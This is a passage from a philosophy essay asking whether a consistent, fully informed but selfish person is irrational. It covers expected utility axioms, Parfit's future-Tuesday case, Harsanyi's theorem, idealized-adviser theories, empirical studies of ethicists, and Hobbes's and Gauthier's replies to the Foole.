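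Carl, Ruth and Edna all satisfy Continuity. Carl's middle outcome is the acorns, which he values at 1. A 0.2 chance of keeping the money, with the family getting it otherwise, is worth more to him (2), and a 0.05 chance is worth less (0.5). Ruth's middle outcome is Carl keeping the money, which she values at 10. A half chance of feeding the family, with acorns otherwise, is worth more to her (25.5), and a 0.1 chance is worth less (5.9). Edna has no middle outcome in the table, but a half chance of the sack is worth 1,000 to her, which is more than a 0.4 chance is worth and less than a 0.6 chance is.

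These calculations don't depend on what the numbers represent. Edna is consistent even though she would let everyone on earth starve for one more acorn, and Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger would be just as consistent. Johanna Thoma makes the general point in a handbook chapter that decision theory prescribes no particular ends and only rules out certain combinations of attitudes.

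The axioms exclude some concerns, though not the ones moralists usually complain about. Someone who likes money but would never accept any risk of a stranger's death, however small, to gain a pound violates Continuity, which requires her to take the gamble if the chance of death is small enough. Carl doesn't violate it, because he would take the gamble.

### Why maximising expected utility isn't utilitarianism

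Utilitarians think that we should bring about as much well-being as possible, counting everyone equally. Because decision theorists also talk about maximising utility, it is easy to suppose that they are recommending the same thing. But the two theories add up different things. Expected utility is a sum over the possible outcomes of an act, while the total well-being W in an outcome o is a sum over people, where w₁ is the first person's well-being, w₂ the second's, and so on:

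W(o) = w₁(o) + w₂(o) + … + wₙ(o)

An expected utility calculation includes only one agent's utilities. Other people's well-being affects it only if the agent cares about them. Carl maximises expected utility when he keeps his £100, although a utilitarian would tell him to give it away.

The axioms also give us no way to compare one person's utility with another's. We could multiply all of Carl's numbers by 1,000 without changing any of his preferences, so it is meaningless to say that he gets more utility from £100 than the family gets from its food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people with identical preferences over Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. For one of them, a trip to Cardiff is a dream come true, while for the other it is merely the best of a bad lot. To be impartial between Carl and the family, Ruth needs a way to compare their enjoyment, and she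 has to get it from somewhere other than the axioms.

### Maurice's holidays

The candidate with three contracts has another possible defence, which raises a problem for the axioms themselves. He could say that keeping A when he might have had C is a different outcome from keeping A when he might have had B. If he draws enough distinctions like this, his preferences no longer form a cycle.

John Broome uses this kind of defence against what he calls moderate Humeanism, the view that preferences must be consistent but that no preference is irrational on its own. He makes the argument in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Mamou reconstructs it step by step in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018).

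Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But offered a choice between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering. This looks like a cycle. Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he stayed at home when he could have gone to Rome. Call the cowardly way of staying at home H(M) and the other way H(R), and his preferences are in perfect order:

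H(R) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H(M)

Maurice's explanation is reasonable, but anyone could give one like it. If people may distinguish outcomes however they like, then no pattern of choices violates Transitivity, and the dean's candidate is as consistent as anyone. Transitivity does imply that Maurice prefers H(R) to mountaineering, but he can never act on that preference, because staying at home is H(M) whenever he has the option of mountaineering.

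Broome suggests two remedies. We could count outcomes as different only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent when the difference doesn't justify a preference. Either way, we would be calling some preferences irrational however well they fit with the rest. Moderate Humeans can't say this, so Broome concludes that they must either stop being Humeans or accept that rationality allows any pattern of choices.

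Gustafsson adopts a version of Broome's remedy, treating outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He needs a rule like this because otherwise the candidate could refuse the dean's opening offer by arguing that A minus $20, when he could have had A for nothing, is worse than B. But Gustafsson's defence of Transitivity then relies on a premise that Hume's followers reject.

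James Dreier defended the Humean in 1996 by proposing that we ask Maurice what he cares about. If he cares about how staying at home compares with the alternative he is turning down, his preferences are fine. But if he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed and didn't care, he is irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice prefers H(R) to mountaineering, even though he could never face that choice.

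Mamou objects that this test gives the wrong result for someone he calls Mauricette. She makes the same choices as Maurice, and they make as much sense as his, but what bothers her is going to Rome when she could have stayed at home, because it makes her homesick. She loves skiing, so she has no particular preference for H(R) over mountaineering.

Mamou himself replies to Broome that decision theorists assume from the start that a description of the options includes everything the agent cares about. Whether Maurice has three options or four is therefore a question for some other theory, and the moderate Humean's claim is only about consistency once we have settled that question. He admits that an argument against Humeans might still succeed at that earlier stage.

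This only postpones Broome's question, but I think the Humean has a fair answer, close to Dreier's. What someone cares about depends on more than what he chooses. The candidate who discovers he has lost $60 will probably be dismayed, and won't be consoled by his contract's more interesting history. If all he cares about is pay and prestige, his preferences really are cyclic.

The drawback of this answer is that someone who sincerely cared about the history of his contracts would escape criticism, however pointless the concern.

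### Future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man with an especially pointless pattern of concern. The man cares equally about all his future pleasures and pains, except that he is indifferent to those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day, and that he will be the one who suffers it.

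This man can satisfy all the axioms. Suppose the agony would count as −100 on an ordinary day and the mild pain as −1. He multiplies whatever happens on a future Tuesday by zero, so he compares 0 with −1 and chooses the agony. Parfit still thinks the man's preference is irrational. If Parfit is right, instrumentalism is false, because a final preference can be irrational even in someone who is consistent and has all the facts right.

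Sharon Street defended the man in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). According to Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguishes two versions of him. In one, he starts to care about the pain when Tuesday arrives at midnight. His earlier self books an agonising operation for Tuesday, and his Tuesday self tries to get out of it. This conflict makes it hard to judge the original preference.

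In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, doesn't mind the pain on Tuesdays either. He feels it, but with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Street argues that once we imagine Indy in detail, he is not so obviously irrational.

Chappell thinks Indy seems sane only because he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon and lost track of the days, he could tell it was Tuesday when he stopped minding pain. He cares whether pain makes him suffer, whatever day it is. To test whether Indy is really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. One gives him moderate suffering on Wednesday. The other gives him intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday so that he doesn't detach himself from the pain. If Indy chooses the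 Wednesday session, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses the Tuesday session, he no longer seems reasonable.

Chappell's test isolates the preference that Parfit had in mind. But the judgment that this preference is irrational still rests on intuition, and a Humean can reply that it is merely bizarre. Comparing wants with beliefs doesn't support the intuition. It would be irrational to believe without evidence that gravity stops on Tuesdays, partly because arbitrary exceptions make a theory less likely to be true. But a want isn't true or false, so an arbitrary exception can't be a fault in it for that reason. Parfit's complaint must be that the man ignores a reason he has, which is that the agony will hurt. That is a claim about substantive rationality, and consistency doesn't establish it.

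Even someone who agrees with Parfit can't apply his verdict directly to Carl. Almost nobody thinks the day of the week makes a pain matter less, but many people think it matters whether a pain is their own, their sister's or a stranger's. Showing that Carl's distinction is as arbitrary as the Tuesday one would take a further argument, apparently a moral one.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi tried to get from the axioms to utilitarianism. His aggregation theorem of 1955 applies them twice, to how good prospects are for each person and to how good they are morally. He links these with a principle that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call Ex-Ante Pareto. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. It follows that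 the moral value V of a prospect X is a weighted sum of its utilities for the people concerned, with every weight positive:

V(X) = k₁U₁(X) + k₂U₂(X) + … + kₙUₙ(X)

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people sharing fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we can set each person's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Suppose Ann values an apple at 0.8 and Bob values a strawberry at 0.5. The moral scale assigns 1 to a banana for both, 0 to a coconut for both, k to a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and m to the reverse.

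1. For Ann, an apple is as good as a 0.8 chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, Ex-Ante Pareto implies that giving Ann an apple has a moral value of 0.8k. By the same reasoning, giving Bob a strawberry while Ann gets a coconut is worth 0.5m.
2. Now toss a coin. On one plan, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. On another plan, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.
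3. Each of them has the same chances on both plans, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the plans are equally good.
4. If x is the moral value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, then 0.5x = 0.5(0.8k) + 0.5(0.5m), so x = 0.8k + 0.5m.

This result is striking because Harsanyi derives the adding instead of assuming it. But one of his premises, Ex-Ante Pareto, is a moral one. It implies that nothing matters morally except how things go for individuals, which rules out, for example, the value of a wilderness that nobody will ever visit. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) describe the principle as "ethically loaded". Carl's preferences violate it, because even if the family could be fed at no cost to him, which would be better for someone and worse for nobody, he still wouldn't care. Yet his preferences satisfy all four axioms, so he can reject Ex-Ante Pareto consistently.

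The claim that moral value obeys the axioms is also a substantial assumption. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two equally deserving patients. Many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to choose one of them outright. But if giving the dose to either patient is equally good, the axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than choosing either one outright. Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi along these lines in 1967.

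The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. If k and m are both 0.5, giving Ann an apple is better than giving Bob a strawberry, by 0.4 to 0.25. If k is 0.3 and m is 0.7, giving Bob the strawberry is better, by 0.35 to 0.24. We can't discover the right weights by studying people's preferences either, because we could double all of Ann's utilities and halve her weight without changing anything. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that weights can often be separated from utilities, but only by abandoning the expected utility framework. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by assuming that people's well-being is comparable and adding a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

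Even with equal weights, the result may not be utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities needn't measure amounts of well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5, but if one has ten units and the other has none, the total is only about 3.2. A utilitarian would say these outcomes are equally good. To rule out such cases, we would have to assume that a guaranteed amount of well-being is no better for a person than an even chance of double that amount or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Broome finds this assumption implausible at first sight, though they think there may be indirect support for it.

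Another of Harsanyi's arguments, from 1953, seems better suited to someone like Carl. In it, you choose between prospects with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone affected, with that person's tastes. If you satisfy the axioms, you will choose whatever gives people the highest total utility, even if you care only about yourself. A selfish man who might turn out to be one of the famine's victims would want somebody to send food. But Carl knows who he is, and none of the axioms requires him to choose as if he didn't.

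## Would better information and clearer thinking change what people ultimately want?

Perhaps Carl would stop denying that he owes strangers anything if he were better informed or thought more clearly. New information changes instrumental preferences. Someone who mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin will stop wanting to drink it once he learns what it is, but he will still want gin.

Bernard Williams, who uses this example in *Internal and external reasons*, points out that we can describe the man's mistake in two ways. We can say he wants to drink what is in the bottle, a desire he has only because of a false belief. Or we can say he wants gin, in which case nothing is wrong with the desire, but he falsely believes that drinking this stuff would satisfy it. Either way, Williams says, he has no reason to drink it, though he thinks he has.

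Carl already agrees with Ruth about how many people are starving and what £100 buys, so he has no such mistake to correct. But he may know these facts only as figures, and may never have asked how his indifference to strangers fits with the other things he cares about. Several philosophers have thought that filling gaps like these would change even some of people's final preferences.

### Deliberating from the motives you have

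Williams is an internalist about reasons. He thinks a person has reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motivations could lead her to do it. These motivations, which he calls her "subjective motivational set", include loyalties, emotional reactions, long-term projects and habits of evaluation as well as ordinary desires. Deliberation that depends on a false belief isn't sound, so the man who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol. A person can also have reasons she doesn't know about, because she hasn't yet worked through the deliberation or has missed a relevant fact.

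Finding means to ends is only a small part of what Williams counts as deliberation. Someone who wants to do two incompatible things may realise that she can do one today and the other tomorrow. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would be entertaining. Imagination can also change what someone wants. A man who longs to live on a remote island might lose the desire once he pictured the winters there in detail, and another man might acquire it the same way. Williams thinks there is no fixed boundary between this kind of thinking and inspiration or conversion.

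So Williams could agree that Carl has a reason to give. Suppose Carl still resents the neighbours who ignored his own family when it had nothing to eat. If he thought about that resentment, he might come to see the famine differently. But if nothing he cares about would lead him to help, however well he deliberated, Williams thinks he has no reason to help. We could still call him selfish or cruel. Williams objects only to also calling him irrational, and writes that "the trouble with the egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality".

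His argument concerns Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insist that he join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might say there is a reason for him to join, whatever he wants.

1. If something is a reason for Owen to join, it must be possible for him to join for that reason.
2. He would then need a motive, which he could get by coming to believe what his family say.
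3. The family's moving speeches might give him both the belief and the motive, but that wouldn't show that they were right. He would have to acquire them by thinking about the matter correctly.
4. So the family must mean that Owen would want to join if he deliberated rationally, whatever motives he started with.
5. But deliberation has to start from some motive, and none of Owen's leads to the army.

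The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on the usual reading, this argument has no force against anyone who denies that reasons must be able to motivate. John McDowell attacked a later step in "Might There Be External Reasons?" (1995). He argued that someone might come to see a matter correctly through a good upbringing or something like a conversion, without deliberating from motives he already had. People sometimes learn to appreciate music this way. If McDowell is right, Carl may have a reason to give that he can't reach by deliberating. But his failure to see that reason would be a gap in his upbringing, and we would still need an argument that he is reasoning badly.

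### Brandt's therapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the relevant facts. Nobody praises, blames or rewards the person during this process, so that only facts and logic can change the desire. A girl who has avoided all dogs since one bit her might lose her aversion if she kept picturing ordinary, friendly dogs. A man who grew up poor might likewise lose his urge to hoard money.

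Brandt's test goes further than Hume, because a desire can fail it without resting on a false belief. The girl may know that most dogs don't bite. But the test depends on how facts affect a person's desires, and they can affect them in almost any way. If Ruth watched hundreds of films about famine, she might become numb to them. Brandt would then have to call her compassion irrational. If Carl watched the same films and remained indifferent, Brandt would have to call his indifference rational.

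Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who has been offered a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask which job he would prefer after the therapy. Velleman objects that nobody can confront the bare facts. We have to represent them in words, pictures or some other way, and different representations of the same fact affect people differently. A table of death rates and a photograph of one dying child may represent the same famine, but they probably won't affect Carl in the same way. If he would give after seeing the photograph but not the table, Brandt needs to say which one counts. Showing Carl both doesn't solve the problem, because the order might matter.

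Brandt also needs a step from rational desires to morality. He suggests that an act is morally wrong if it would be prohibited by the moral code that fully rational people would support for their society, and he argues that they would choose a broadly utilitarian code. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that people would choose this code mainly because of the benevolence they already have, and much less because of the therapy. This seems right about Carl. If he has no benevolence before the therapy, he may have none afterwards, and he would then support whatever code suited him.

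### Railton's adviser

Peter Railton's version avoids a difficulty with asking what we would want if we knew everything. A lost tourist has good reason to ask for directions, but he wouldn't want to ask if he knew everything. Railton therefore imagines a fully informed version of the person advising the actual one. As Loeb (1995) quotes him, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him feel worse, and an informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want water.

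This shows what is good for Lonnie, and an informed Carl might advise his actual self to keep his £100. For morality, Railton asks what people would rationally approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. By that standard, Carl should probably give. But counting everyone equally is part of Railton's account of morality, and he doesn't claim that rationality requires it of Carl.

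In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) openly says that moral requirements can apply to a rational person who has no reason to obey them. He borrows Hume's example of the "sensible knave", who breaks his word, cheats and steals whenever it suits him. The knave understands justice perfectly well and uses the idea in his own calculations, since he needs to know who is really just and who only appears to be. He can say "Yes, my attitude is unjust", and then "But what is that to me?" Railton thus believes that there are moral facts, but roughly shares the instrumentalists' view of practical reason.

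### Could anyone be that well informed?

David Sobel raised a difficulty for such advisers in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). To tell Carl whether to become a monk or a soldier, the adviser must know what each life would be like for him. Descriptions may not be enough, just as someone who has never been in love may not learn what love is like from novels. So suppose the adviser lives both lives. If he is a monk first, his memories of the monastery will affect how he experiences the army, so he won't learn what it is like to be a soldier who has known nothing else. If he forgets each life before starting the next, he will have to recover his memories at the end to compare the two lives. He may then find that he loved the monastery while he was a monk and despised it while he was a soldier, and it isn't clear which judgment he should trust.

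The pseudonymous writer Gwern replies in *Against utilitarianism* that Sobel expects the adviser never to make mistakes. We trust our judgments about many smaller choices even though we are fallible, so an adviser might be very reliable even if he couldn't compare a few lives. A commenter under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* questions whether living a life is always the best way to judge it, since a heroin addict may think heroin is an excellent idea without that being a reason for anyone else to take it.

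Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a different worry, which bears more directly on Carl. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to empathise with her friends to understand how much this hurts them, but the woman herself may have no empathy. If so, she may care as little about the adviser's wishes as someone who hates chocolate would care that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself wanted her to order chocolate pie.

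Rosati also doubts that the adviser could be a single person. Someone who can fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of cheerful insensitivity may have to change so much between them that she has no settled character on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows such an adviser is hard to imagine, but doesn't prove one impossible. He adds that her objections don't apply to more modest theories, in which the adviser knows only what the actual person is capable of knowing.

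A modest adviser won't help show that Carl is irrational, though. If the adviser has to feel what the starving feel, he may well want Carl to give, but Carl can say that the adviser is a different man with different feelings. If the adviser keeps Carl's feelings, he may be as indifferent as Carl.

It is also unclear why informed desires should matter more than actual ones if desires can't be true or false. David Enoch pressed this point in "Why Idealize?" (2005). We replace a watch's battery because we want the watch to show the right time, which doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If whatever the watch showed were automatically correct, we would have no such reason to replace the battery. Similarly, Enoch thinks improving our desires makes sense only if they are supposed to track something that is worth wanting whether or not we want it.

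Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers Enoch that we want people to have an accurate idea of what they are choosing. If you are testing which ice cream someone likes best, you make sure she doesn't still have toothpaste in her mouth, and you can do that without assuming that one flavour is the correct one to like. This is a good answer, but it supports only a limited use of information. Carl should understand what hunger is like before he decides how much it matters to him. If he understands and still doesn't care, the ice cream comparison gives us no reason to think he has made a mistake.

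### Would fully rational people agree?

Michael Smith goes further in *The Moral Problem* (1994), arguing that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and that all fully rational people would want the same things. On his account, fully rational people have no false beliefs, know all the relevant facts, and have made their desires as coherent and unified as possible.

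Suppose Carl wants to help his sister when she is ill, worries about an old schoolfriend and once felt upset about a fox in a trap. These concerns would make more sense together if he also had a general desire that nobody should suffer. If he thought systematically, he might therefore acquire that desire, which would give him a motive to help the starving. If everyone who reasoned like this arrived at the same desires, Carl would have a reason to give to the starving, whatever he wanted at the start. Smith would have shown this while keeping the link between reasons and motivation that Williams insisted on.

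To reach this conclusion, Smith needs people to agree on something moral, since they might all agree just to look after themselves. He also needs to explain why they would agree at all. He points out that argument has helped to settle some moral disputes that once looked permanent, such as the one over slavery. This is some evidence of what human beings do when they argue. But people on both sides of that dispute already shared many concerns, and some slaveholders had false beliefs about the people they enslaved.

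Richard Joyce accepts much of Smith's account of reasons but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks the desires people would end up with depend on those they started with. Carl could instead unify his concerns by wanting good things for those he is attached to, and treat the fox as a passing upset. Edna, who cares only about acorns, has nothing to unify. Smith might reply that attachment is an arbitrary place to draw the line, but the demand for coherence alone doesn't show that it is, and Carl already knows all the facts.

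Sharon Street expects informed people with different starting values to keep wanting different things. In "Constructivism About Reasons" (2008), she argues that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values and the facts. She discusses Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. Knowing how much his victims suffer only makes him better at causing it. Street accepts that such a man would have reason to torture people. She thinks this is less shocking than it sounds, because he would be very unlike any real human being, and an actual tyrant probably has other values that his cruelty frustrates.

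Neither Smith nor Street can point to a fully rational person, so each has to argue from what reflection involves. If it involves only learning facts and making one's desires cohere, Street's position seems stronger, because Caligula can do both and remain as he was. To show that Caligula would change, Smith would have to add a standard for desires other than coherence, and anyone who denies that such standards exist will ask what supports it.

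### What happens to real people

Studies of real people can't settle what rationality requires, but they do bear on the causal claim that clearer thinking makes people more moral.

In 2013, 28.6% of the people who answered LessWrong's survey of its readers identified as effective altruists. *To what extent does improved rationality lead to effective altruism?* says that this was far above the rate in the general population, even allowing for intelligence, but lists several reasons why rationality might not be the cause:

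- The respondents may have meant different things by "effective altruist".
- Some underlying trait may attract people to both rationality and effective altruism.
- People who are already effective altruists may be unusually keen to improve their reasoning.
- The two communities may have grown together by accident, because they had some early members in common.

The author, Jonah Sinick, was an example of the third possibility. He cared about strangers as a young teenager, before he had heard of cognitive biases, and he started reading LessWrong because a friend showed him some posts about utilitarianism. One commenter thought the figure of 28.6% was strangely low if effective altruism just meant being effective at helping people, and suspected that many readers were rejecting particular values that came with the label.

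Another commenter suggested that rationality pushes people toward extremes. Someone who hears about Singer's drowning child and can no longer fool himself with bad excuses might start giving much more, or he might admit that he never cared much about strangers. If this is right, clear thinking could make Ruth more generous and leave Carl more comfortable with his indifference.

Psychologists have looked for a link between reflective thinking and moral judgment using dilemmas in which you can save several people by killing one. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, gave people three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants who did the puzzles before judging the dilemmas were more willing to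 approve of the killing than those who did them afterwards. Participants who solved more puzzles were also more willing to approve. Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, found a similar association between reasoning and such judgments across eight studies.

Reflective people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas don't show that they care more about everyone's welfare. *'Utilitarian' Judgments in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Do Not Reflect Impartial Concern for the Greater Good* (Kahane et al., 2015) reports four studies comparing people's answers to these dilemmas with their other attitudes. In one, people who approved of sacrificing one person to save more were also more sympathetic to egoism and gave less money to charity. In two others, people's answers had no connection with their views about helping distant people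 in need. A person who doesn't care about any of six strangers could easily approve of pushing one off a bridge to save the other five.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, has studied people who think about ethics for a living. In *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), he found that academic libraries were missing about 50% more of their fairly obscure contemporary ethics books than of comparable philosophy books on other subjects. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed American professors about how people ought to behave and how they themselves behaved. Their results about eating mammals, such as cows and pigs, were:

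| | Thought regularly eating mammals was bad | Had eaten one at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other subjects | 19% | 45% |

The ethicists were three times as likely as professors in other subjects to disapprove of eating mammals, but differed much less in what they ate. They did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any issue in the survey. Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found mostly the same results, except that ethicists there did report eating less meat.

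These comparisons can't show whether studying ethics changes people, because people choose their own subjects. Someone might become an ethicist because she finds it hard to behave well. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer avoided this problem in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020) by randomly assigning the discussion groups of 1,332 students to one of two topics. Some groups read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and could also watch a video about it. The other groups studied giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied vegetarianism agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

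The researchers also obtained receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards this fell to 45% among students who had studied vegetarianism and stayed at 52% among the rest. In a follow-up, the researchers gave Rachels's article to 730 students, half of whom also saw footage of factory farms. The proportion who thought factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the footage made no detectable difference. Because all these students read the article, the follow-up is weaker evidence than the first experiment that the article, rather than something else during those few days, changed their views.

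An hour or so of philosophy thus seems to have changed what some students bought for lunch, but it may not have changed what they ultimately wanted. Rachels argues that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, and that factory farms do this. Most students probably disliked cruelty to animals before they read him, so they could have given up burgers because they learned what they were buying, like the man in Williams's example who gives up the petrol. The experiment didn't include a group of students who had no objection to animals suffering, who would have been the most like Carl.

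## Can self-interested agents reason their way to moral rules?

Even if Carl never comes to care about other people, he has to live among them, and selfish people also want neighbours who keep promises and don't steal. Some philosophers think this gives even a selfish person enough reason to accept moral rules.

### The Foole

Thomas Hobbes argued that people escape a war of all against all by making covenants, or binding agreements, and that justice consists in keeping them. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he discussed an obvious objection from a character he calls the Foole, who says there is no such thing as justice. The Foole admits that people make agreements and call it unjust to break them, but he thinks each man has to look after his own welfare, and he asks why it should be against reason for a man to break an agreement when he would gain by it. His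 most tempting case is a crime that leaves the criminal too powerful to fear anyone, as when an heir kills the king, his father, and takes the throne.

Hobbes answers that the Foole has misjudged the odds. Nobody is strong or clever enough to survive without allies. If a man breaks his word and lets people see that he thinks this reasonable, they will accept him into their society only by mistake, and he can't count on their mistakes. He may get away with it, but success doesn't make a foolish gamble sensible. Rebels can't reasonably expect to succeed either, and if they succeed, they teach others to overthrow them in the same way.

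Hobbes's reply to the Foole is good advice for most people who are thinking of breaking an agreement. But Hobbes accepts the Foole's assumption that acting reasonably means serving one's own interests, so his reply fails wherever breaking an agreement really is safe. A prudent Foole would also make it safer by hiding his opinions from others.

### A swap by post

David Gauthier looked for an answer that would work even when the Foole could cheat safely. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983) starts with Jane, who wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away. If Brian will be there unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane only has to estimate how likely his father is to need him. Gauthier calls this a parametric choice, because her decision has no effect on what Brian does. But if Brian wants to go only when Jane is there, each has to guess what the other is guessing, and the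 choice is strategic. Gauthier thinks that selfish people reason well about parametric choices but get into trouble with strategic ones.

The best-known example of this trouble is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Carl has some golf clubs and a stranger called Nadia has a telescope. Each values their own property at 1/3 and the other's at 2/3, so they agree to swap by post. They will never deal with each other again, no court will bother with the matter, and each must decide whether to post a parcel without knowing what the other has done. In this table, Carl's payoff comes first:

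| | Nadia posts the telescope | Nadia keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Carl posts the clubs | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Carl keeps them | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If Nadia posts the telescope, Carl gets 1 by keeping his clubs and only 2/3 by posting them. If she keeps it, he gets 1/3 by keeping his clubs and nothing by posting them. So he does better by keeping them, whatever she does. If Nadia reasons the same way, they both keep what they have and get 1/3 each, when they could have had 2/3 each by posting.

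People who care about others can face the same problem. Gauthier counts as an egoist anyone whose aims have no necessary connection with other people's aims. Two philanthropists could be in a prisoner's dilemma if one cared only about famine and the other only about malaria. He therefore blames the rule of always maximising, rather than selfishness, for the bad result.

Gauthier's approach also avoids a difficulty with Harsanyi's argument about people who might turn out to be anyone. Carl could reject that argument because he knows who he is. Gauthier assumes Carl knows this and asks what he should do when dealing with others who also know who they are.

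### The constrained maximiser

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever will get him the most. A constrained maximiser does her part in a fair arrangement when she expects the others to do theirs, even if she could gain by cheating. She doesn't cooperate with people she expects to cheat, so she keeps her golf clubs if she thinks Nadia will keep the telescope.

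A straightforward maximiser may also keep his word to someone he deals with every week, because he wants her to go on trusting him. But he will cheat her the last time they meet, and a constrained maximiser won't.

If everyone could see exactly what others were like, constrained maximisers would clearly do better. They would swap with one another and get 2/3, while straightforward maximisers would get only 1/3 because nobody would swap with them. Gauthier assumes, more realistically, that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often tell what they are like but sometimes get it wrong.

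Suppose people meet at random, and write:

- r for the share of constrained maximisers in the population
- p for the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate
- q for the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will trust him and be exploited

In every other case, both people keep what they have and get 1/3. We can then work out what each kind of person should expect.

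1. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r, and they cooperate with probability p. This gives her 2/3 instead of 1/3, so it adds rp/3 to her expected payoff.
2. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r, and he exploits her with probability q. She then gets 0 instead of 1/3, so this subtracts (1 − r)q/3.
3. A straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one with probability r and exploits her with probability q. He then gets 1 instead of 1/3, so this adds 2rq/3 to his expected payoff.

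Their expected payoffs are therefore:

Constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

Straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained maximiser does better when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which simplifies to:

p/q > 1 + 1/r

When half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than cheats only if p/q exceeds 3. Suppose they recognise each other 80% of the time (p) and are exploited in 20% of their meetings with cheats (q), so that p/q is 4. Their expected utility is then about 0.43, compared with 0.40 for cheats. If q rises to 30%, p/q falls to about 2.7, and constrained maximisers do worse than cheats, with 0.42 compared with 0.43.

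Constrained maximisers have to be much better judges of character when there are few of them:

| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |

This is a better answer to the Foole than Hobbes gave. The Foole is right that he would gain by cheating someone who trusted him, but people who think as he does get fewer chances to make a deal. The inequality proves that someone with purely selfish aims can expect to do better as a constrained maximiser if enough other people are constrained maximisers and can tell one another from cheats. Whether real people meet this condition is an empirical matter. An unusually good liar might still do better by cheating, because q is only an average.

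The calculation also ignores the possibility that one constrained maximiser will trust another who doesn't trust her, and so lose out by accident. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, allows for such accidents but finds a more serious problem. He argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single person entering a population that simply follows rules, not for rational people who are all choosing strategically.

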